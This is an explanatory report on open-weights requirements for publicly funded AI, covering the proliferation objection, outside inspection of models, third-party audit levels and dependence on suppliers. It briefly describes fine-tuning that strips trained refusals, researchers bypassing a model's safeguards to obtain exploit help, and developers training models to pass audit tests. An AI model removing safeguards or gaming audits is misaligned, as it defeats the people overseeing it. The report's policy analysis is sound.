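# Open-weights requirements for public AI and the proliferation objection

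## Public AI, open weights and the objection to release

Public AI is artificial intelligence developed by governments, universities, non-profit groups or coalitions of them for a stated public purpose and under public accountability. Its advocates want an alternative to the present market, in which a few companies own the most capable models and set the terms of use for everyone else. Many advocates also want public models to be open, so that anyone can download, examine and adapt them. An open-weights requirement obliges a publicly funded or publicly governed project to release its model in this way.

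Many AI safety researchers raise the proliferation objection to open-weights requirements. They argue that as models grow more capable, open release gives more people the means to misuse them, and that no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The dispute matters to the officials who write funding conditions, because projects in Spain, Singapore, Switzerland and elsewhere already spend public money on models.

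### Weights, training and release

The models in question are neural networks: layers of simple computing units in which each unit passes numbers on to the units of the next layer. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and training is the process that sets them. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, describe training as a loop. The network makes a prediction, the training program compares it with the correct answer and calculates the error, and every weight then shifts slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. For a single weight w, the usual form of the adjustment is:

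new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A language model repeats this loop over an enormous amount of text, predicting the next word or word fragment each time. Developers describe a model's size by its number of weights, so a "7B" model has seven billion. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

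Pretraining, the first and most expensive phase of training, gives the model its general grasp of language and facts. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, selected datasets, such as medical texts or people's ratings of the model's answers. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, run on the host's servers and are not part of the weights.

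Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can train the model further on other data and so change how it behaves, usually for a tiny fraction of what pretraining cost. Safety researchers call this tampering, and a modified copy that someone else distributes is a derivative. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face uploaded more than 500 derivatives within a week, according to Sieker and colleagues. Most were compressed versions, but the American company Perplexity soon published one that answered questions on which the original had followed Chinese censorship. The white paper rightly mentions it as a worthwhile product of openness. It also shows that an outsider can undo a behaviour that the developer trained in, and refusing to help with a crime is also a trained behaviour.

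Developers vary in how much of a model they release. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation, all under open licences. The Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading releases, lists 16 components that a developer could publish, and most models on the market labelled "open" include little beyond the weights. In spring 2025 Sieker and colleagues found that very few leading models were fully open. They gave OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as an example. The Swiss model Apertus, also fully open, followed later that year.

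The difference between an open-weight and a fully open release matters a lot to someone who wants to audit a model. It makes little difference to the proliferation objection, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

### The white paper and its capstone model

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the white paper, and the think tank Open Future supported it. Sieker and colleagues call an AI system public when outsiders can see who governs it and how, when its makers answer to the public, when anyone can obtain its main building blocks (such as the data and the model) on fair terms, and when it serves a stated public purpose. They group these requirements into three categories. "Public attributes" covers openness and accessibility, "public functions" covers the purposes a system serves, and "public control" covers who governs, funds or produces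 it. Public control is the minimum condition, although it need not mean state ownership.

Few projects meet all of this, mainly because a handful of companies own the computing power. The paper therefore proposes a "gradient of publicness" with six levels.

| Level | What it covers | Example | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that companies share openly | PyTorch, a software library from Meta | Low to moderate |
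| 2 | Company platforms that also serve public ends | Hugging Face | Low |
| 3 | Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI Factories | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Publicly provided components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings | High |
| 5 | A complete public system on commercial computers | OLMo | Low, at least for computing |
| 6 | A complete public system on public computers | Alia, a Spanish model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Moderate to high |

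Downloadable weights do not move a model far up this gradient. Sieker and colleagues rate the publicness of the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models as limited because their makers disclose too little about training data and methods. The gradient also does not measure capability. A small model for a regional language and a model that matches the best in the world would rank equally if the same kind of institution built them in the same way.

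The authors' principles of governance state that the key components of AI models, including weights, "should be released under open source licenses" for anyone to use, study, modify and redistribute. They add the qualification "where possible" for training data but not for weights. This is a principle, not yet a rule. Another of their principles is that governments should attach conditions to public investment, above all to publicly funded computing time, and they name openness as one of the goals those conditions should serve. A ministry that accepted both principles would have an open-weights requirement.

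The most ambitious part of the plan is the "capstone model". Sieker and colleagues want governments to prioritize at least one fully open model that stays close to the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models. They argue that public-interest developers who lack computing power mostly depend on adapting models that companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have chosen to release, with incomplete information about how those companies made them. A permanently open and democratically governed capstone would give these developers a foundation of their own, from which they could derive smaller and cheaper models. Sieker and colleagues want public money to pay for both training and running the capstone.

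They are less consistent about how good the capstone model has to be. In one place its abilities should be "approaching" those of the best proprietary systems, in another "comparable" to them, and in a third the model "aspires to remain at or near the frontier". They also advise governments against an expensive race to build the largest models, and warn that a public model could become obsolete quickly. These positions are hard to reconcile, because staying near a frontier that companies keep moving means keeping up with at least part of the race.

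### What the other proposals ask for

The white paper builds on three proposals from 2024, not all of which take its position on weights.

In the main text of its paper *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*, the Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and advocates, does not require the release of weights. It asks for public access, public accountability and "permanent public goods". Public access here means everyone can use essential AI tools free or at cost. The Network says publishing code often fails to achieve this because people also face linguistic, geographical and economic barriers. It includes "open source AI" among the terms that specify too little to guarantee a public benefit.

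The Network even treats open release as something of a trap for public model builders that have no public computers to run their models on. They must release the models openly if the public is to have them at all, and they then depend on outside funding while commercial hosting companies profit from their work. The Network takes this point from a seminar on GPT-SW3, a Swedish model, and suggests usage fees as one remedy. It also imagines public systems with guardrails against tasks that carry a high risk of use in disinformation campaigns. Such guardrails are secure only if the public body keeps the weights or the guardrails can withstand tampering. Much of what the Network wants would therefore fit hosted access, in which people use a model on servers whose operator keeps the weights and can monitor or withdraw the service.

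Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, leans further towards openness. Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman wrote its paper on the subject, *Public AI: Making AI Work for Everyone, by Everyone*. One of the paper's three goals is open, accessible public goods at every layer of the technology. According to The Decoder, the paper recommends that companies make their models and tools available as open source, and that policymakers invest in open AI infrastructure and favour public AI in procurement. Tech Brew (2024) lists further requests to lawmakers: research funding, antitrust action, financial incentives and protections for workers. Going by these accounts, Mozilla advises companies to open their models and asks governments mostly for money and market rules, but it does not call for a requirement that every publicly funded model have downloadable weights.

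The third proposal is *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at an American university. Its definition of public AI, quoted in Lockwood's notes on the paper, has two parts. The first is layers of the technology, including model development, that the public provides, owns and operates, and the second is regulation of private AI companies in the style of public utilities. The definition contains no rule on releasing weights, so a government could satisfy it with a model that it owned, ran on its own machines and never let anyone download. According to Sieker and colleagues, the regulatory part includes restrictions on foreign ownership, control and investment. The concern behind those restrictions is in tension with releasing weights that anyone in any country may copy.

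Public AI varies at least as much in practice as in theory. In a later Vanderbilt paper, *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Karun Parek examine nine countries and find four approaches, which Vanderbilt Law School lists as outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. These labels describe who provides the AI but don't specify whether its weights are released.

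Some doubt about how much release achieves also comes from within the open-source camp. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), a paper in favour of public institutions for AI, argues that weights alone are "inert" and that without computers to run them, further training, local adaptation and usable interfaces, they serve only a small elite with money and engineers. This weakens the case for treating a download link as public access. It may also weaken the proliferation objection a little, since a wrongdoer needs hardware and skill too. But one skilled group with rented computers can do harm, while a public service needs more because it has to work for millions of people.

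### Two claims in one objection

The proliferation objection joins two claims that need different evidence.

The claim of wider misuse is that releasing weights removes control over who uses a model and for what. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for harmful requests, block them and close accounts. It can't do this when someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, and tampering can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. For harm to follow, the model must have an ability that a wrongdoer needs, the wrongdoer must be able to run it, and the same help must not be just as easy to get elsewhere. Whether these conditions hold varies by model and can change within a year.

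The claim that released weights cannot be recalled applies to a harmless translation model as much as to a dangerous one. Once other people hold copies, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one.

Either claim can be true without the other. A hosted service with careless monitoring may permit a good deal of misuse, but its operator can shut it down once the misuse is discovered. A weak open-weight model can't be recalled, but it does no harm. The serious case is a capable open-weight model that proves more dangerous after release than its testers believed, because no one can then correct the mistake. A clean record so far, even a long one, is therefore only a partial answer to the objection.

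Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford stated this objection early and carefully in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had brought substantial net benefits for most software and most AI. But they warned that some highly capable models, which they expected in the near future, might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits. They argued that developers should not release such models openly, at least at first, and should look for other ways to share them. The paper appeared about six months after GPT-4, and its argument was a forecast about models that nobody had yet built.

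### Why the capstone sharpens the dispute

Much of what public AI projects produce falls outside that warning. A collection of voice recordings or a small model for Catalan offers little to an attacker. The capstone could fall within it, because Sieker and colleagues define its abilities relative to the frontier rather than at a fixed level. If the best closed models become much more useful to an attacker, the capstone has to match them or fail in its purpose. A government that adopts the demand is promising to release models whose abilities no one has yet measured, and Seger and colleagues singled out the most capable models.

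Sieker and colleagues fear that open models will fall too far behind proprietary ones, and they want more public computing power to prevent it. The objectors consider this capability lag useful. It is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, during which defenders can learn what the new ability does while its owner can still restrict it. A capstone a year behind the frontier would preserve some of this time, while one that kept level would leave almost none. The white paper gives no figure for how far behind the capstone would be.

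Advocates and objectors also disagree about the permanence of open release. Advocates see it as protection against a later government or company that might want to close the model, while objectors are concerned that nobody can revise the decision to release it.

Sieker and colleagues do not address this argument. Their white paper does not discuss how people might misuse released weights or whether the weights could be recalled. In one sentence, they note that early debate about open-source AI focused largely on safety risks and that support for open models is growing. Elsewhere they call for frameworks for assessing and reducing risk, which they list under digital rights, and for public investment in open safety tools such as Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Safety Institute. They also accept limits on openness for personal data and some security-related benchmarks. The danger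 they associate most with openness is that companies will take value from public data and give nothing back.

The white paper's view of AI partly explains why its release rule has no exceptions. It advises governments to treat AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, and holds that the characteristics of public AI "remain constant regardless of an AI system's architecture or capabilities". If this is right, a rule without exceptions is reasonable, and societies can deal with misuse of AI much as they deal with misuse of other software. Objectors argue that at least one of these characteristics, openness, should depend on capability. A funder who adopted the white paper's principle as it stands would have no guidance from it on what to do if pre-release tests showed that the capstone model had a dangerous ability.

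## Deciding what outsiders need to hold a model to account

A funder deciding whether to require the release of weights first has to know what the release is for. Advocates of public AI say one purpose is accountability, meaning that people outside the project should be able to check a publicly funded model. They argue that release lets outsiders inspect the model, that inspection reveals its faults, and that someone with authority then makes the people responsible correct them.

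*Transformation numérique et égalité de genre en Suisse* (Dougoud, Amarelle and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Swiss Federal Chancellery and the federal gender equality office, describes testing a commercial chatbot for bias. The tester can only send it questions, by hand or through a software interface. The company often does not disclose which version is answering, and the same question may get a very different answer a few hours later. Some methods of detecting bias require access to the model itself, which commercial vendors generally withhold. Published weights remove these obstacles because the file stays the same, and anyone who has it can repeat a question a thousand times or examine the network directly.

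Hardware still limits who can inspect a model's weights, since a 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the memory of a home graphics card. In practice, only universities, companies and well-equipped amateurs can inspect a model that size, but they are still a much larger group than a developer would invite.

### Apertus, a public model with everything published

The later steps are harder to test because few public models have been in use for long. Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, has been available since September 2025. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. According to the launch announcement, EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, CSCS committed over 10 million GPU hours (each an hour's work by one AI training chip) to Apertus and to research on more specialized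 models. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities, provided further funding.

Apertus was released in two sizes, 8B and 70B, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, lists as public the training data, code, weights, methods and alignment principles (the values the developers tried to train in). The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* adds the data preparation scripts, evaluation tools and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when in training a behaviour appeared.

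The training data for Apertus comes mainly from named public collections. heise online's *Apertus tested* lists several versions of FineWeb, StarCoder, FineMath and the free part of CommonPile. The team excluded websites whose owners had asked automated programs not to copy them, and applied the requests in force in January 2025 even to pages that others had collected earlier. Few AI developers make a promise like this that a website owner can check.

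After a year, Apertus had a sizeable following and some clear weaknesses. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported four million downloads from Hugging Face. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 derivatives. AI Singapore made one of these derivatives for Southeast Asian languages, and chose Apertus partly because researchers can see exactly what went into it. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate administrative documents, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

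Some early users called Apertus "unusable". The project's website describes it as competitive with the top open models of its size, but Ibrahim notes that the original 70B version scored well behind similar open-weight models on the team's own benchmarks, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore thinks openness accounts for some of the gap, because a fully open developer can't use some data. Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, replied in Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model* that the critics had mistaken the model for a finished chatbot, when it is a foundation for other people's products.

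The team released version 1.5, a continuation of the first model, on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). According to *Apertus 1.5*, by the Zurich digital agency Liip, the 70B version was trained on two trillion more tokens (words or word fragments) and now accepts images and, experimentally, audio. Liip had tried Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, and found that the new version gave more useful answers and followed instructions better. Apertus still lagged on the agency's top priority, which is that sources support every part of an answer, and Liip had not used it in any client project. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027.

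So the first two steps work well for performance faults. Outsiders found the weaknesses quickly and without asking permission, and the next version improved on several of them.

### What the bias test changed

Bias is a harder case. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, December 2025) reported that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. According to Dougoud and colleagues' summary of the results, the systems described women and gay and bisexual people with emotional adjectives such as "empathetic" or "sensitive", and associated men with competence, pragmatism and rationality. Apertus gave similar answers but added that every person is unique and that one should avoid stereotypes.

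The test found a real fault, but the test did not require open weights. ChatGPT, a closed model, showed the same pattern. Full openness should have helped with tracing the pattern back to the training text, but Dougoud and colleagues do not report that anyone did this, and they give reasons to expect little from it. The models learn such associations from an enormous body of writing that reflects society as it is, and nobody can select or correct that much text by hand. They conclude that transparency alone is not enough. *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, SATW's interview with the Zurich ethicist Ning Wang, likewise presents transparency as a precondition rather than a solution.

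One of the developers responded to the findings by saying that the team had applied filters against gender bias and sexist content, that the first version did not yet take full account of gender, and that this work had to continue with experts. Version 1.5 appeared less than eight months after the test. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the new version incorporates feedback from the first release. The announced improvements are in image and audio input, reasoning, instruction following and tool use, and do not include reduced bias. Dougoud and colleagues, writing a month before the release, credited the developers with the will to keep working on the problem but reported no correction. The visible results of the test are therefore a developer's acknowledgement of the problem and the test's inclusion in a government study.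 The team may have reduced the bias without announcing it, and anyone could check by putting the same questions to both versions.

This is difficult partly because the developers of an open model see little of how people use it. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), the Apertus team began to get direct feedback from real-world use only in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo. Until then, the team had to rely on other people to report faults.

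It can also be unclear who is responsible for a fault. When Liip's search tool gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population, the model was only partly to blame, because the software that looks up documents had failed to select the latest source. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes Alpha Chat, which the public-interest group Current AI built on Apertus in seven weeks. Responsibility for a fault in Alpha Chat can be unclear in the same way. Here open weights do help, because a tester who finds a fault in the chatbot can give the original model the same prompt and see whether it has the fault too.

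Once the tester knows who is responsible, someone must still be able to insist on a correction. Nadja Braun Binder, a professor of public law at the University of Basel, told Swissinfo that Swiss protection against discrimination by AI is "fragmented". The European Union passed a law in 2024 that requires providers of high-risk systems to act against bias, but those duties have not yet taken effect. Dougoud and colleagues recommend that Switzerland adopt public registers of algorithmic systems and regular bias audits.

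Research on shared resources suggests why this third step is so often weak. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems over long periods. The institutions that lasted tended to have monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence. Publishing weights creates many potential monitors but no penalties. A public funder can supply penalties, for example by withholding the next grant of computing time until the developer has answered every documented fault. That condition would work just as well for a model with private weights, provided someone independent could test it.

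### What weights show without data

Some advocates of public AI doubt that weights alone permit much inspection. In *Position*, the conference version of *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) compare open weights with traditional open-source software. Source code lets people see how a program works, rebuild it and check its makers' claims, but people who have only a model's weights often lack the training data, the reasons for selecting it, the post-training methods and the computing details. Without these, Tan and colleagues argue, outside researchers cannot verify safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does. They "can only observe outputs", which the paper calls phenomenological auditing. Developers also make many important safety decisions before release, when they choose data and pretrain the model.

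The claim about outputs is too strong, because researchers have learned a good deal about the insides of models whose training data they never saw. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019 but not its training text. Three years later, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the smallest version completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They altered signals inside the network, watched how the answer changed, and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, as mainly responsible for completing the sentence correctly. An outsider who could only send questions to the model could not have run that experiment.

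A second example is closer to the concerns of public AI. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Chris Wendler and colleagues at EPFL examined Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. They gave it tasks with a single correct answer in a language other than English and read off the most likely word at each layer. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer was often more likely than the word in the required language, which overtook it only in the later layers. A government that wants a model for a minority language has reason to care about this finding, which required access only to the weights.

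These studies also show the method's limits. Wang and colleagues explained one narrow skill in a very small model. Dougoud and colleagues point out that, for the large models now in use, even an expert cannot say exactly why a chatbot produced one sentence and not another. Weights can to some extent reveal how a model arrives at an answer, but usually not which training texts led it to do so or whether the developer followed its own rules in choosing them. Tan and colleagues are right on those points. Tan has an interest in the conclusion, since he belongs to the Public AI Network and Current AI, and the paper uses that conclusion to argue for public AI.

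### The least access for each purpose

Accountability covers several jobs, and they need different things. The table gives the least access with which a competent outsider could do each one.

| Purpose | Least access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit: measuring biased answers | Hosted use of a fixed version | Does not explain the cause |
| Bias audit: tracing the cause | Weights, data and code | The data is too large to read |
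| Study of the model's internals | Vetted access to weights | Somebody chooses who gets in |
| Replication: repeating an experiment on the model | Public weights | Large models need costly hardware |
| Replication: repeating the training | Data and code | Very high computing costs |
| Copyright check | Data, or a searchable index of it | Owners must trust that the list is complete |
| Verifying which version is deployed | Hosted use plus vetted access to weights | The operator can change the service the next day |

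Independent science is the only row in which public weights are the minimum. A vetted researcher could repeat an experiment on a private model, but replication is most valuable when a sceptic can do it without the original team's approval, perhaps years later, when a host may have retired the model. Independent science is therefore the best accountability reason for requiring open weights.

Weights are a poor substitute for training data on copyright questions. A model that reproduces long passages of a novel has almost certainly trained on them, but it can also train on a novel without reproducing it. If the developer publishes the data, the novelist can search it for the book.

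Several of the other tasks also need data, which an open-weights requirement does not provide. Sieker and colleagues are stricter about releasing weights than about releasing training data, but for accountability the stricter rule should apply to the data, subject to privacy and copyright. A project could even publish its data and code but let only vetted researchers study the weights. Anyone who wanted the model would then have to repeat the training, at great expense. However, outsiders could not easily confirm that the published data had produced the private weights.

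Public weights only partly solve the separate problem of checking a deployed service. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how the same weights can behave differently depending on the operator's hidden instructions, filters, tools and rules for passing questions between models. They call changes to these settings "configuration drift", which can make an audit out of date within days. One remedy they propose is a statistical signature. An auditor might put the same questions many times to a reference copy and to the public service, then compare how often each answer appears. A difference too large to be chance means the service runs another model or another configuration. If the weights are public, any user can try this, but the operator's filters and instructions will complicate the comparison.

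### Inspection without public download

Researchers who want to study a model's internals can use the National Deep Inference Fabric as a partial alternative to downloading the model. Northeastern University leads this research service, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and keeps large models running on shared computers. A researcher uses a free software library called NNsight to write an experiment that specifies which values inside the network to record and which to change. NNsight sends these instructions to the server, which runs the model with those changes and returns the recorded values. This lets a small university group study a model far too large for its own machines.

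The service works with models whose weights are already public, so it mainly helps users who lack the hardware to run them. A public body could use the same design for private weights, but it would have to stop users from recording the weights or enough internal values to reconstruct parts of them. Stricter controls would rule out some legitimate experiments.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication can create enough trust in the most capable models, because many safety details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They instead want independent auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, as accountants do with company finances. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence its findings deserve.

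| Level | Duration | What auditors get and do | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of one system, with some safety filters switched off; see limited internal information | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of training data and logs, staff interviews; repeat some of the company's own tests | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
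| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verification designed to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

Auditors at the two lower levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. By Magnolfi's estimate, the first Apertus was well over a year behind, whereas the white paper's proposed capstone model should be within a year.

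A government would in some ways learn more from an AAL-2 audit than from downloading the model's weights. The auditor sees training records, internal decisions and past incidents, none of which are in the weights. But the public has to trust the auditor's findings, and the auditor cannot compel anyone to act on them. Brundage and colleagues look mainly to customers, insurers and governments to do that, and suggest making audits a condition of public procurement.

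Advocates of release reply that developers control the access they grant. Tan and colleagues note that AI companies offer outside evaluators access, sometimes with a thousand dollars or more of free use, which the EU's code of practice encourages. But the companies may still monitor what evaluators do and cut them off, and evaluators often cannot tell which version of a model they are testing or whether it behaves the same way in public use. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern. They acknowledge that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on internal information, and they propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and companies.

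A developer who monitors an audit can read the test questions and train the model to pass them. An auditor can prevent this by running the tests on a private copy of the weights, even if the weights aren't public. A funder could therefore require the developer to deposit the weights with a second institution, such as another university or a regulator, and let that institution decide who may examine them. The developer then couldn't read the tests or end an auditor's access. The government could still do both by pressuring the institution or changing its rules, so citizens who want to check a model that their own government uses on them have the strongest reason to insist on public weights.

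## Deciding whether release reduces dependence on a few companies

Advocates also argue that release reduces suppliers' power over users. A hospital, ministry or small company that builds on a closed model depends on its supplier, which can raise the price, replace the model with one that behaves differently, or end the service. A government with authority over the supplier can order it to do any of these. Nobody can do this to weights the user has already downloaded, and the user can run that copy unchanged for as long as they have a machine to run it on.

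### Two suppliers in 2026

The clearest case so far began on 9 June 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models running.

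Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the alarm to researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government had already let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again the week before, but foreign partners had to wait longer.

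Losing the newest model for nearly three weeks while the older ones still work is a fairly mild interruption, but a foreign ministry should worry more about how it happened. The customers had done nothing wrong and had no say, and American organisations got their access back first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Buying through a different distributor would not have helped. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable on their cloud platforms, and all three lost it because one company controlled the model.

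People who worry about proliferation can see the same events as a successful recall. The government believed a model was dangerous, and within hours nobody could use it, which would be impossible with an open-weight model. But this recall probably prevented little harm. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI.

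A supplier of open weights can change its mind, as Meta did. The company had released the weights of its Llama models for years, and many developers built on them. In April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. Fortune (2026) reported that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products, and *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the launch as a pivot away from open weights. Four months later Meta partly reversed course. It released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and in October it published the weights of a much larger model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

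People who had downloaded Llama still had it after April, but they lost the prospect of a better Llama the following year. That is a large loss in a field where models become outdated within months, and a download does not protect users from it. Users can also lose the right to run the copy they have. Tan and colleagues point out that Llama's licence is explicitly revocable, so a company that depends on the model could lose permission to use it while still holding the file. A public funder can avoid this problem by choosing a licence without a revocation clause.

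Users who leave American suppliers may also come to depend on Chinese developers for updates. AFP's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) describes Chinese developers as dominant in open-weight models and names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as the front-runners. This dependence is weaker than that of a subscription, because no one in China can switch off a copy running in another country. But the developers still decide what the next model can do and whether to release it.

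### What a downloaded file leaves in other hands

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who are critics of the technology industry, raise a more general doubt about the power argument. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024), they argue that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. They accept that it lets people examine, reuse and extend models. But an AI system also needs data, human labour, development software and computing power, and a few companies control most of these, as well as the routes to customers. One of their examples is Meta's PyTorch library. Because developers everywhere build with it, Meta can easily fit their work into its own systems.

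They add that companies use talk of openness to win over lawmakers. Garrido-Merchán calls this "openwashing" and lists it, along with the shortage of computing power, among the main threats to shared ownership of AI.

Tan and colleagues reach a similar view through economics. A public good in the strict sense is one that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published file of weights comes very close to this, but running the model does not, because each processor can serve only a limited number of people at once and its owner can turn people away. Tan and colleagues call the largest open models "impure public goods". They compare them to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything. They also compare them to lighthouses that shipowners paid for through "light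 dues", and say that much depends on who collects the dues. Cloud companies that collect them profit from publicly funded models, which was the Public AI Network's complaint, but a public or non-profit host, such as the Public AI Inference Utility, could collect them instead.

Usage data may give closed companies a more lasting advantage than hardware does. A company that runs one popular service can learn from its users' questions, complaints and corrections. When hundreds of separate organisations run an open model, each holds a small part of this information and few share it. Tan and colleagues describe how this affects open-source programmers, for whom the cheapest way to use a leading coding model is often a subscription tied to the company's own software. The software captures their instructions and the way they review and fix the model's work, which helps the company improve its closed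 product.

These criticisms are persuasive about the industry, but they address a larger claim than many public bodies need to make. A canton that wants its translation tool to work next year with the same model and at a predictable cost can get that from a downloaded model and a modest server, without weakening Amazon or Nvidia.

### Who can run what

How modest the server can be depends mainly on memory. A model normally needs all its weights in fast memory while it runs, so the requirement is roughly:

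memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers commonly publish each weight at 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding the weights to 8 bits halves the memory they need with very little loss of quality, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again with a somewhat larger loss. Conversations take up additional memory.

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, far fewer than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. *GLM-5*, Z.ai's project page, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion weights, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts about 753 billion from the published files. GLM-5.2 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network work on each token, and Z.ai says 40 billion weights are active at any one time. This design reduces the amount of calculation but saves no memory, since the next token may need different parts.

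The table shows how much memory the weights alone need and how many Nvidia H200s, a type of data-centre graphics processor, could hold them. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, and the calculation leaves a tenth of it free.

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | H200 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 16 | 140 GB | 2 |
| 70B | 8 | 70 GB | 1 |
| 70B | 4 | 35 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 1,488 GB | 12 |
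| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 744 GB | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 372 GB | 3 |

Real installations need more processors. APXML's *GLM-5.2* gives a minimum of 16 H200s for the 16-bit version, because operators usually buy these processors in servers of eight. The 4-bit version needs four processors instead of three, because the people who compress GLM-5.2 keep some weights at higher precision, which brings the actual files to about 450 GB.

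An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so running the full version of GLM-5.2 takes the budget of a company, a university or a government. The 4-bit 70B model fits across two good gaming cards. Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer whose graphics processor can use all of the machine's memory, falls between these extremes. A version with 512 GB went on sale in October 2026 from $22,299, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). Two of them would cost about $45,000 and could hold GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. Meta promotes the same pair for Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active.

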